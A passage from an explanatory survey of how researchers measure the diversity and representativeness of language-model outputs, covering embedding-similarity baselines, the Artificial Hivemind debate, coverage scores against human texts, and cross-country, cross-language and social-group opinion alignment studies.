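A separate set of human reviews covered 98% of the perspectives. With personas, Gemini covered 98% of the aspects but only a third of the perspectives. In every condition, GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest aspect coverage but covered more perspectives than Gemini. Personas helped the three larger or newer models most, while a higher temperature worked better for the two OLMo models.

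Aspect coverage is a lenient measure because a single sentence in 100 reviews is enough to count an aspect as covered. The effective number of aspects is stricter. Majer and colleagues report entropy in bits, so the effective number is 2^H rather than e^H. The human reviews' 5.02 bits correspond to about 32 equally common aspects. GPT-4.1 mini's plain reviews had about 9, and even Gemini's persona reviews had about 22.

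A set of answers can have high aspect coverage but low perspective coverage. Suppose some readers of a novel write only about the romance, others only about the disappointing ending, and others only about the prose. A model writes 100 reviews that all praise the plot and the prose, then add one sentence about something else, sometimes the romance and sometimes the ending. Together the reviews mention every aspect, but each has nearly the same mix, and none reads like the work of someone who cared only about the ending.

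The star ratings show more directly that the models repeat one judgement. On ten of the books, human reviewers gave an average of 3.52 stars with a standard deviation of 1.30, while GPT-4.1 mini gave an average of 4.07 with a standard deviation of 0.57. Personas lowered the model's average to 3.48, close to the human average, but raised the standard deviation only to 0.70, so the simulated reviewers still disagreed much less than the human ones.

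The ratings are important evidence because the perspective groups don't directly record verdicts. Two reviewers can discuss the same aspects and reach opposite conclusions, and the researchers found that some aspect groups mixed praise with criticism. They also fixed the number of perspectives at five in advance, although readers may divide into two camps over one book and ten over another.

The human sample also seems to have been larger, at 500 reviews per book, which makes rare perspectives easier to find. The difference in sample size can't explain the whole gap, though. A perspective that only 1% of reviewers share would appear in 63% of random sets of 100 reviews. Even if four of the five perspectives were that rare, 100 human reviews would cover 71% of the five on average, and no model covered more than 52%.

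## Measuring similarity between outputs, and the baseline it needs

Counting claims or perspectives takes many steps, and each can introduce errors. A simpler method turns each answer into an embedding and calculates how similar the embeddings are. It works on any set of texts and needs no labels, but the score means little until researchers know what to expect from a group of people.

### Cosine similarity

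One can picture an embedding's list of numbers as an arrow pointing in some direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, a and b, line up:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here d is the number of entries in each list, and ‖a‖ is the length of arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

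Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, and no single number has a simple meaning. But suppose an embedding had only three, representing a text's topic, style and position on the voting age.

| Text | Topic | Style | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for votes at 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Essay against votes at 16 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Rap for votes at 16 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Each arrow has a length of √14. The two essays score (9 + 4 − 1)/14, or 0.86. The essay and the rap in favour score (9 − 4 + 1)/14, or 0.43, and the remaining pair scores 0.29. The average over all pairs, called the mean pairwise similarity, is 0.52. With 50 answers, there are 1,225 pairs to average.

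The highest score goes to the two essays, which disagree about the voting age but share a topic and a style.

### What else affects the score

Real embeddings also mix viewpoint with other properties of a text. Wright and colleagues avoided using them to group claims because a claim and its negation have nearly identical embeddings. Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that different models' texts share meaning but differ in form, a distinction that embedding similarity hides.

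Answer length may also affect measured similarity. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared 23 open models with people in 13 languages, and the models' answers were about four times as long. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap in similarity between models and people, so length probably didn't cause the gap. The cut is a crude control, though, because it leaves many human answers whole but keeps only the openings of most model answers.

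A low similarity score isn't always a good sign either. The smallest models in that study appeared to write varied answers in Japanese and Basque, but many were incoherent strings of characters.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) made this measure prominent. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests, which have many possible good answers, from real messages to GPT-4. More than half asked for creative content. The researchers had more than 70 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They described 25 of the models in detail, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

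When a model answered the same request several times, the mean pairwise similarity of its answers was above 0.8 for 79% of model and request combinations. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight of the 25 models, on average.

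In their best-known example, they asked models for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. The raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Scores from language models, reward models and judge models correlated less well with the average human rating when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model that wrongly scores one of several equally good answers above the others could train a model to give only that one. Part of the drop is statistical, however. If people rate a set of answers almost equally, the ratings vary little, so the correlation falls even if the judge is no less accurate.

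Finally, they tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely tokens based on the model's confidence. They reported that 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8 with this method, even at a temperature of 2. They concluded that developers need to train models differently, so that users don't have to find the right settings themselves.

### One river, not two clusters

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these claims. It used answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models, along with new answers from 15 newer models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of these 15 wrote 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics.

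A two-dimensional plot of embeddings discards most of the differences between them. The original type of plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new answers, depending on the topic, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked for clusters with three methods that use many more dimensions.

| Clustering method | Clusters per topic, new answers | Clusters for "time", original answers |
|---|---|---|
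| Mixture model | 20–52 | 42–44 |
| Density-based | 6–17 | 5 |
| Graph-based | 4–23 | 4 |

Every method found more than two clusters at its main settings, but the counts differ too much between methods to reliably show how many ideas there are. At coarser settings, the density-based and graph-based methods found exactly two clusters in the original answers.

A more direct test is to record what each answer compares time to. Claude Fable 5 did this for almost all the answers, using their text rather than their embeddings. Among the 750 new answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Among the original answers, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. The second cluster therefore described the answers poorly, but the models did concentrate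 heavily on one idea.

The new answers also contained a long tail of rarer comparisons, such as candles and glaciers. Most of these came from 132 answers, all from five models, that offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. Two equally common metaphors would give a value of 2, so "two clusters" overstates the variety for someone who receives just one metaphor.

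The metaphors about time were unusually repetitive. In samples of the new answers, the most common idea accounted for 68% of metaphors about time but only 23% of those about nature. It is also unclear how many people would choose a river, which is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts to find out, but they didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

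### What a score of 0.8 means

A null baseline is the score a measure gives when the effect it is meant to detect is absent. Jiang and colleagues used answers to different requests as their baseline. Two people answering the same question would easily score higher than this baseline because they would be writing about the same topic.

Schaeffer and colleagues chose a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. They found these pairs by clustering embeddings for 50 requests and by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15 requests.

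| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20 |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32 |

By this measure, a metaphor about a river and one about a thief could count as evidence of convergence. When the researchers compared pairs that shared an idea with pairs that didn't, the pair with the shared idea scored as more similar only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

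An effect remains even against the stricter baseline. The 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues reported is about two to three times the rates for pairs with different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept this remaining convergence as real. The ratio is approximate because Jiang and colleagues describe 61.2% as a share of pairs, but their chart appears to show the average for each request. If so, the comparable baseline rates are 7% and 22%, and the remaining effect is larger.

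The stricter baseline still can't show whether models are narrower than people, because it includes only pairs with different ideas, and in any group some people have the same idea. In the town where residents split 70/20/10 on the voting age, 54% of random pairs share a position. If two letters score 0.9 when they take the same position and 0.7 when they don't, letters from random pairs of residents would average about 0.81, but the baseline would be 0.7.

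| Split across the three positions | Mean pairwise similarity |
|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.77 |
| 70/20/10 | 0.81 |
| 91/7/2 | 0.87 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.90 |

A model that reproduced the town's views perfectly would score above 0.8 and seem to have collapsed. The difference between its score and the residents' score would reveal narrowing.

The finding that about eight models contributed to the 50 most similar answers has the same problem. If each model's answers were completely distinctive, all 50 would come from one model. If the models were indistinguishable, the 50 would be like a random draw and would include answers from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight lies between these extremes, but no one has measured the equivalent number for 25 human writers.

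### Comparing models with people

Davey and colleagues supplied part of the missing human baseline. They used 390 open-ended prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, and the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| One model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

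The gap of 0.20 comes from comparing one model with several people, as the web search baseline did, so it overstates how much more repetitive a model is than a person. Comparing two models with two people is fairer and gives a gap of only 0.09.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much similarity comes from answering the same question. If unrelated answers score 0.11 here too, two models' answers score 0.64 above that baseline, and two people's answers score 0.55 above it. Answering the same question would then account for about 85% of the models' similarity above the baseline, and the other 15% would be extra similarity between the models. The estimate is loose because the 0.11 comes from different prompts, in English only.

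Davey and colleagues also measured how many four-character sequences two answers shared, and answers from one model overlapped about twice as much as answers from two people. The higher similarity within one model is therefore not an artefact of embeddings. The overlap test detects repeated wording, but it doesn't establish that the answers express the same viewpoint.

The human baseline has only about three answers per prompt, and the study tested only open models. In Basque, unlike in the other languages, people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Generally, the better a model translated into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were. Improving models' command of smaller languages may therefore make their answers less varied, although the study doesn't show that better command of a language causes the drop in variety.

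*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had written for prompts on a Reddit forum. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones, according to both human judges and three automatic methods. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) uses very similar prompts as its baseline, which removes much of the effect of topic. Some convergence between models remained in all seven aspects of narrative it measured.

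### Better prompts or different training?

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording a request could increase variety. They tried five alternatives to the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]", such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to consider what most models would say and do something else. All five made the embeddings more diverse in most comparisons.

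The effect on ideas was less clear. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the labelling model could classify, but the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance. The rewordings may therefore have varied the language more than the ideas. For stories, Hatzel found that neither telling models what to avoid nor changing the temperature made a meaningful difference.

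Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, doesn't prove that training has to change, particularly since a reanalysis of min-p's original human tests found no gain in diversity. Jiang and colleagues hadn't tested a change to training, but they wanted a solution that didn't depend on users. Better prompts meet that condition only if companies add them automatically. Skobelev and colleagues restored much of the variety in survey answers by training models on human responses, so training can help too.

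Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may miss some of the variety in creative answers, and that their contrast between rivers and weavers may oversimplify that variety. They plan to test other sampling methods alongside training that rewards variety.

### How much of the human range do models reach?

A similarity score shows how tightly answers cluster but not which human answers are missing. Yang and colleagues developed a method that shows both:

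1. Split a collection of human texts at random into a reference half and a comparison half, then embed all the texts.
2. Measure the distance from each reference text to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the same half. The median of these distances is the radius, ε.
3. Draw a neighbourhood of radius ε around every reference text and check which neighbourhoods contain a text by the model.
4. Repeat the check with the comparison half in place of the model's texts, to see how well an equally large set of human texts does.

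The method produces two scores:

coverage = (reference texts with a model text within ε) / (all reference texts)

in-boundary rate = (model texts within ε of a reference text) / (all model texts)

Coverage and in-boundary rate work like coverage and validity for a list of viewpoints, except that they compare the model's outputs with individual human texts instead of a list. Suppose four people are asked for uses of a rope, and they suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's answers are close to three of the four human answers (both lasso answers and the swing), so its coverage is 3/4. Two of its three answers are close to a human answer, so its in-boundary rate is 2/3.

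Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks: suggesting uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated nouns, and writing short Harry Potter fan fiction. The table shows the averages across the models at two temperatures.

| Task and measure | Models, T = 0.3 (%) | Models, T = 1 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope: coverage | 20.8 | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Rope: in-boundary rate | 97.1 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
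| Nouns: coverage | 22.0 | 55.2 | 89.4 |
| Nouns: in-boundary rate | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.0 |
| Fan fiction: coverage | 39.9 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| Fan fiction: in-boundary rate | 97.3 | 95.9 | 89.9 |

Across both temperatures, the models covered 35% to 47% of the human texts, depending on the task, while the human samples covered about 89%. Larger models had no consistent advantage. When the outputs of several models were pooled, each added model increased coverage by less, and the pool still covered less than a single human sample.

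Raising the temperature increased coverage but put more answers outside the human range. Yang and colleagues treat these answers as arguably less useful. But even at the higher temperature, the models' answers fell inside the range slightly more often than the comparison humans' did, so by that standard the models weren't yet producing too many unusual answers. At a temperature of 0.3, the models' answers were much closer to typical human answers than people's answers are to one another.

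The shortfall was largest for the least typical human texts. Coverage fell as the texts became more unusual for both people and models, but it fell further for models. In one comparison using Qwen2.5 7B, the human-written fan fiction that the model covered named more of the original characters and places and contained more dialogue. The passages it missed were more likely to include characters from outside the series and sentence fragments.

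The percentages depend on the radius. On the rope task, the models covered about 21% as much as the human samples with a small radius and 60% as much with a large one. The models covered less at every radius tested, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its size.

Closeness in the embedding space also means different things in different tasks. Two people and two judge models checked 600 pairs of nearest neighbours. Among pairs that counted as a match, they found the suggested uses of a rope clearly similar 77% of the time, but the events in fan fiction only 32%. Some of the difference in style between the human and model fan fiction may arise because the human texts came from a website where fans publish for one another, while the models wrote complete stories to order. The researchers also didn't limit the number of texts per author, so writers with several stories could appear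 in both human halves and raise the human score.

None of these tasks involves giving an opinion on a contested question, and most of the requests in *Artificial Hivemind* were creative too. A model that usually compares time to a river might still present many arguments about the voting age. Applying the neighbourhood method to such a question would require hundreds of human texts about it and an embedding that separates opposing positions. With the three-number embeddings from earlier, an essay supporting votes at 16 could count as reaching one opposing them, because the two are so similar in topic and style.

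## Measuring whose views are represented: countries, languages and social groups

A model that produces only half of the answers people give to a question might miss some answers from every group or nearly all the answers from one group. To find out which, researchers need to know each respondent's country, religion or age group, so they can compare the model's answers with each group's separately.

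### A correct total can hide two wrong groups

As the town example showed, a model can swap two groups' answers and still match the population as a whole, which can hide large errors. In Wu and Bodhwani's original example, a population consists of two equally large groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other say yes to a question. The model reverses the two figures. Its total is still correct at 50%, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

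A model can match the overall total but get each group's figure wrong, even if it doesn't mix up the groups. If it answered yes half the time for every group, the total would still be exactly right, but each group's figure would be off by 30 points.

Errors about small groups are the easiest to hide. The total is the sum of each group's figure multiplied by its share of the population, so it comes out right whenever

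w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ = 0

where w is a group's share and e is the model's error for that group. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a model could understate the minority's support for something by 45 points, and overstating the majority's by just 5 would cancel the error.

Splitting the population into smaller groups helps only up to a point, because each group contains fewer respondents. A percentage from a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. If 50 of those people are young, rural and Catholic, a percentage for that group has a margin of about 14 points.

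### Three ways to misrepresent a group

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the diversity of model outputs, distinguishes erasure, which leaves a group out, from stereotyping, which reduces it to generalisations. A model can stereotype a group by attributing opinions to it that its members don't hold, or by attributing to all of them an opinion that only some hold.

Among the town's younger residents, 50% want to keep the voting age at 18 (A), 30% want to lower it for local elections (B) and 20% want to lower it for all elections (C). Only younger residents support C.

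| Failure | Example | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The group's view is absent | Asked about the voting age, the model never mentions C | The model's ordinary answers with the group's views |
| The group appears as outsiders imagine it | Told to answer as a younger resident, the model argues for C 80% of the time | The model's answers with those of members and of outsiders imitating them |
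| The group's disagreement is erased | Told to answer as a younger resident, the model always argues for A | The spread of the model's answers with the spread of members' answers |

A model that always argues for A gives the most common opinion among younger residents, so a test that checked single answers for accuracy would not detect a problem.

### Countries and GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the survey method to many countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They gave the questions to one Anthropic model and compared its next-token probabilities with each country's answers. They scored the similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged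 over the questions. This distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which other survey tests use.

By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers think this is probably because most of the training text was in English and most of the people who rated answers were North American, but they didn't vary either one to check. They also looked at the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised that it had no strong effect on which countries' answers were closest to the model's.

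The model's answers were also far more concentrated on one option than those of any country's public. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model's answers generally moved closer to those of people in that country, but this overall improvement can hide stereotyped answers to individual questions. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31% of Russians called it unacceptable, roughly the same share as in the United States, and 42% called it acceptable. The model's probability for "unacceptable" rose from 0.8% by default to 73.9% when it answered as a Russian, and its probability for "acceptable" was only 0.5%, so its answer left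 out most of the disagreement among Russians. The model explained its answer by referring to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) repeated the comparison with 144 World Values Survey questions, 66 countries and eight models. They had each model state the percentage of people who would choose each option and scored these percentages with the Wasserstein-based measure from OpinionQA. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States but only 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar. Its score for China, where its developer is based, was not especially high.

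The average of all the countries' answers was also scored against each country, as a baseline. DeepSeek-R1's score for Chile was 0.895, almost as high as for the United States, but the world average matched Chile even better. The model's high score therefore reflects how typical Chile's opinions are, and the model represents Chileans less well than the world average does. The model also matched most other countries, especially developing ones, less closely than the world average did.

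### Asking the same question in another language

Many people use chatbots in languages other than English, so researchers also ask a model the same question in several languages. They can compare the answers with one another to see whether language matters, and with the opinions of each language's speakers to see whether the differences make the model more representative. Answers in Chinese and English could differ greatly without either resembling what Chinese or American people think.

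In an early study, *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant*, Luo, Puett and Smith compared ChatGPT in February 2023 with Google, YouTube and Wikipedia. They searched for terms such as "Buddhism" in 12 languages and examined the top 50 websites, the top 35 videos and the full Wikipedia article. They asked ChatGPT similar questions five times each.

Google's results depended heavily on the language of the search. Searches in European languages led to pages about philosophy and meditation, the Chinese search returned government sites about how monasteries should operate, and the Thai search led to a page on the difference between Buddhism and ghost religion. ChatGPT's answers to "Who is Amitabha Buddha?" were almost identical in every language and resembled Google's English results. A reader who used only one language would see a narrow range of views on either system, but on Google that range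 differed between languages. Luo and colleagues identified kinds of bias without measuring their size, so the study can't show how much narrower ChatGPT was.

Durmus and colleagues found similar results the same year. When they translated the survey questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were not closest to the opinions of people who speak those languages. In Turkish, the model chose the option that people should be free to call publicly for violent protests. When asked in English how a Turk would answer, it chose the option that the government should be able to prevent such calls, which was the view of 57% of Turkish respondents.

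Liu and colleagues found the reverse two years later. Translating the prompt improved the match with a country in over 82% of 240 comparisons across eight models, ten countries and three kinds of prompt. The table gives the average scores of the eight models for two of the countries.

| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
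| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Told to answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Also given five examples of the country's real answers | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

For China and Germany, translation alone did about as well as naming the country in English, although the paper presents translation as more effective than existing methods. For GPT-5, translation did much worse. Naming China raised the score from 0.835 to 0.895, while asking in Chinese raised it only to 0.860. Asking in German without naming Germany didn't help GPT-5 at all.

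Newer models may account for some of the disagreement with the 2023 result, but the two studies also measured different things. Durmus and colleagues used the probabilities a model assigned to its own possible answers, whereas Liu and colleagues had models state percentages, which mostly tests what a model knows about public opinion. With the second method, a question in Chinese may simply serve as a cue about whose opinions to estimate. For free text, the best evidence that language matters is still the finding by Waight and colleagues that commercial models usually described China's politics more favourably in Chinese than in English. In that study, switching to Chinese made the answers resemble state media, which does not necessarily reflect public opinion.

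### Is country the right division?

A country's average can hide the views of groups within it, just as a world average can. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) therefore compared models with individual people. It used the 2023–24 European Social Survey, which has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. The ten models tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Each model answered 47 questions about values and opinions in English, 20 times each, and its most common answer to a question counted as its position.

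For each person and question, the score is 1 − d/n, where d is the distance between the person's answer and the model's, and n is the number of options. The models' average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. The table shows some of the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten models.

| Groups compared (closer to the models first) | Gap in score |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
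| People who feel most and least comfortable on their household's income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

More educated people, people in white-collar jobs and people interested in politics were also closer to the models. People who spend the most time online had high scores, as one would expect if they write more of the web. People who spend the least time online also had high scores, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

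Sweden and Bulgaria differ in education and income, so social class might have explained the gap between countries. The researchers tested this by reweighting each country's respondents to give every country a similar social mix, and the differences between countries barely changed. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Country and 15 social characteristics together explained 28% to 43%, so more than half of the variation was among people who were alike in all of these respects.

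How much country matters also depends on the questions. For most of the models, country explained much less on 21 questions that describe a person's general values and ask "how much like you" that person is. A Swede and a Bulgarian might value tradition equally but disagree about immigration. Neither set of questions is more correct, but anyone claiming that a model favours certain countries needs to specify which kind of question they used.

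Comparing the models' overall scores is riskier, because a model can score high by choosing the middle of the scale instead of taking a position. If people's answers were spread evenly over five options, always choosing the middle would score 0.76 and always choosing one end would score 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score and Mistral Large the second highest, and both tended to choose the middle. Wightman and colleagues found that some groups' tendency to choose extreme answers mostly didn't explain the gaps between groups. They also dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, many of them on controversial topics.

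Some models were also inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions it answered, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. When the researchers took this variation into account, the overall scores varied considerably, although the main differences between groups held. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) found that the political pattern in models' choices depended on the prompt. It used choices that 843 people in France and 434 in Brazil made between policy proposals, and varied the order of the content and whether the prompt included a person's position on the left–right scale.

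A model that can reproduce a country's average answers also can't necessarily represent the people in it. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) gave two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions of the backgrounds of 685 people from each of the 30 countries in the same European survey. Within countries, the models' answers had almost no correlation with those of the people they were imitating. The study was large enough to detect a pooled correlation as low as 0.02, so sample size doesn't explain the result. Larger models might do better.

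### WorldView-Bench

In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whose perspectives appear in free text, rather than in answers to survey questions with fixed options. Their benchmark has 175 open-ended questions, such as whether museums should return artefacts taken in colonial times. OpenAI's o1 wrote the questions, and another model and two human experts reviewed them.

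GPT-4o identifies the cultural references in each answer and assigns each to one of eight classes: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and "Others". The score is the entropy of the classes' shares divided by its maximum, ln 8, so it runs from 0 for a single class to 1 for eight equal shares.

Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 0.13. Apart from those in "Others", their references were mostly Western. Even Fanar, developed in Qatar, showed much the same pattern.

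Mushtaq and colleagues describe this result as "13% culturally inclusive", but the score of 0.13 isn't a percentage of cultures. A 92% to 8% split between two classes would give the same score, which corresponds to an effective number of about 1.3 equally common classes.

The first of two remedies, a system prompt that told the models to draw on many traditions, raised the average to 0.26, or about 1.7 classes. The second was a system built from several copies of GPT-4o, with one agent for each culture and another that merged their contributions into one answer. It scored 0.94, or about 7.1 classes. The rise from 0.13 to 0.94 therefore compares an average of eight models with a system built on only one of them.

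The score of 0.94 follows almost directly from the design. The system was told to speak for seven cultures and did so in roughly equal amounts, and seven equal shares with nothing under "Others" would score ln 7 / ln 8, or 0.94. GPT-4o both wrote the text and labelled it. The instructions for the Islamic agent named the Quran, the Hadith and the scholar al-Ghazali, the same sources that appear in the benchmark's definition of an Islamic perspective.

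The result shows that GPT-4o can bring up other traditions when told to, so its narrow default isn't simply due to a lack of knowledge. Developers can therefore correct the absence of a culture without retraining the model. But the result doesn't show that Muslims or Latin Americans would recognise the views attributed to them, because the researchers didn't ask any. The Russian answers in GlobalOpinionQA showed that naming a group can change a model's answer without making it accurate. Using a single agent for each culture also makes it easy to leave out disagreement within the culture. Muslims, for example, disagree about whether religious institutions should shape laws, which is another of the benchmark's questions.

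Equal shares are also a questionable target, because they match neither the number of people in each culture nor the culture's relevance to the question. And since "Others" includes references that aren't cultural, an answer that weighed several arguments without attributing them to any culture could score 0, the same as an entirely Western one.

### How models portray social groups

The simplest way to test whether groups are missing is to see who appears when a prompt doesn't mention identity. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases* analysed 500,000 outputs from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that the texts were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to leave out minority characters or give them subordinate roles. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models invent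 profiles of people. All four deviated from real demographic proportions and linked certain groups with particular traits. Both studies concern the people a model writes about, and a model could write about more varied people without expressing more varied opinions.

Researchers can test a model's opinions by telling it to speak as a member of a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, did this with 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States. Some answered as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, gave 100 answers for each identity and question.

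The researchers then checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or of imitators. They used six measures of similarity on four models, giving 24 comparisons per question. On the question of what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, they were closer to the imitators' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, but in only 15 for White people. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

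Wang and colleagues suggest that this comes from web text. People rarely state their identity when they write about immigration, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. In support of this, prompts with a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, usually produced answers closer to those of Black participants than prompts with the label "Black man" did. The instruction may also contribute, because the models had to "speak from the perspective of" a group, which is close to what the imitators were doing, while members could give their own opinion.

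Nearly all the models' answers were also less varied than the members'. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. Many of the models' answers about being non-binary described people ignoring one's pronouns, as if everyone had the same experience, whereas one participant described using both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its wording as varied as people's, but only because the text became nonsense. More recently, GPT-6-sol's simulated Koreans agreed with one another far more often than real Koreans from the same background.

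A model can portray the members of some groups as more alike than the members of others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 30-word texts about men and women from four American ethnic groups, in 13 formats ranging from biographies to horror stories. The model wrote 500 texts for each combination of gender, ethnic group and format, or 52,000 in total. They then measured how similar the texts' embeddings were within each set of 500.

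Texts about African Americans were more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were, by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. A gap of 0.33 means that a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Texts about women were more similar than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations, and among White Americans there was no difference between the sexes. These results held with six other ways of computing the embeddings.

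The two most similar stories about African American men both begin "In a world divided by prejudice" and describe a man who overcomes stereotypes. Stories about Black characters may have more in common partly because the model treats being Black as the subject of a story but rarely does the same with being White. Lee and colleagues had no human-written texts for comparison, so their result shows that the model treated the groups unequally, but not how far its output was from the real variety within any group.

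Adding more detail about identity doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested seven models on 100 questions, using 20 personas described in increasing detail. A single sentence giving the persona's job produced most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently increase variety further, and reduced it on three models. The full set of details, including a life story, produced 13% to 61% more kinds of opinion than no persona. But Yao measured only how varied the opinions were, and a simulated teacher can add variety by expressing an opinion that few real teachers hold.

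## Sources of error that the measurements share

Surveys, coverage tests and neighbourhood scores all depend on people's answers, so a gap in those answers becomes an error in the model's score. For example, researchers can know that few real teachers hold an opinion only if someone has asked teachers. Many tests also use a judge model and an artificial prompt, which add their own errors. The lack of null baselines also makes similarity scores hard to interpret.

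### Who decides what is on the list

OvertonBench did not check whether each viewpoint was reasonable by Sorensen and colleagues' definition. Its list of viewpoints included every group that the software found, even those with only one member. The groups also overlapped, with an average silhouette score of 0.38, where 1 means perfectly separate groups and around 0 means overlapping ones.

A language model also helped shape the list. On the 45 non-political questions, the first participants had no statements by other people to vote on, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had a GPT model write eight for each question, based on the style and values of people from a pilot study. Later participants could vote on human statements too. Wu and Bodhwani describe the general problem that people can't choose a viewpoint nobody has shown them.

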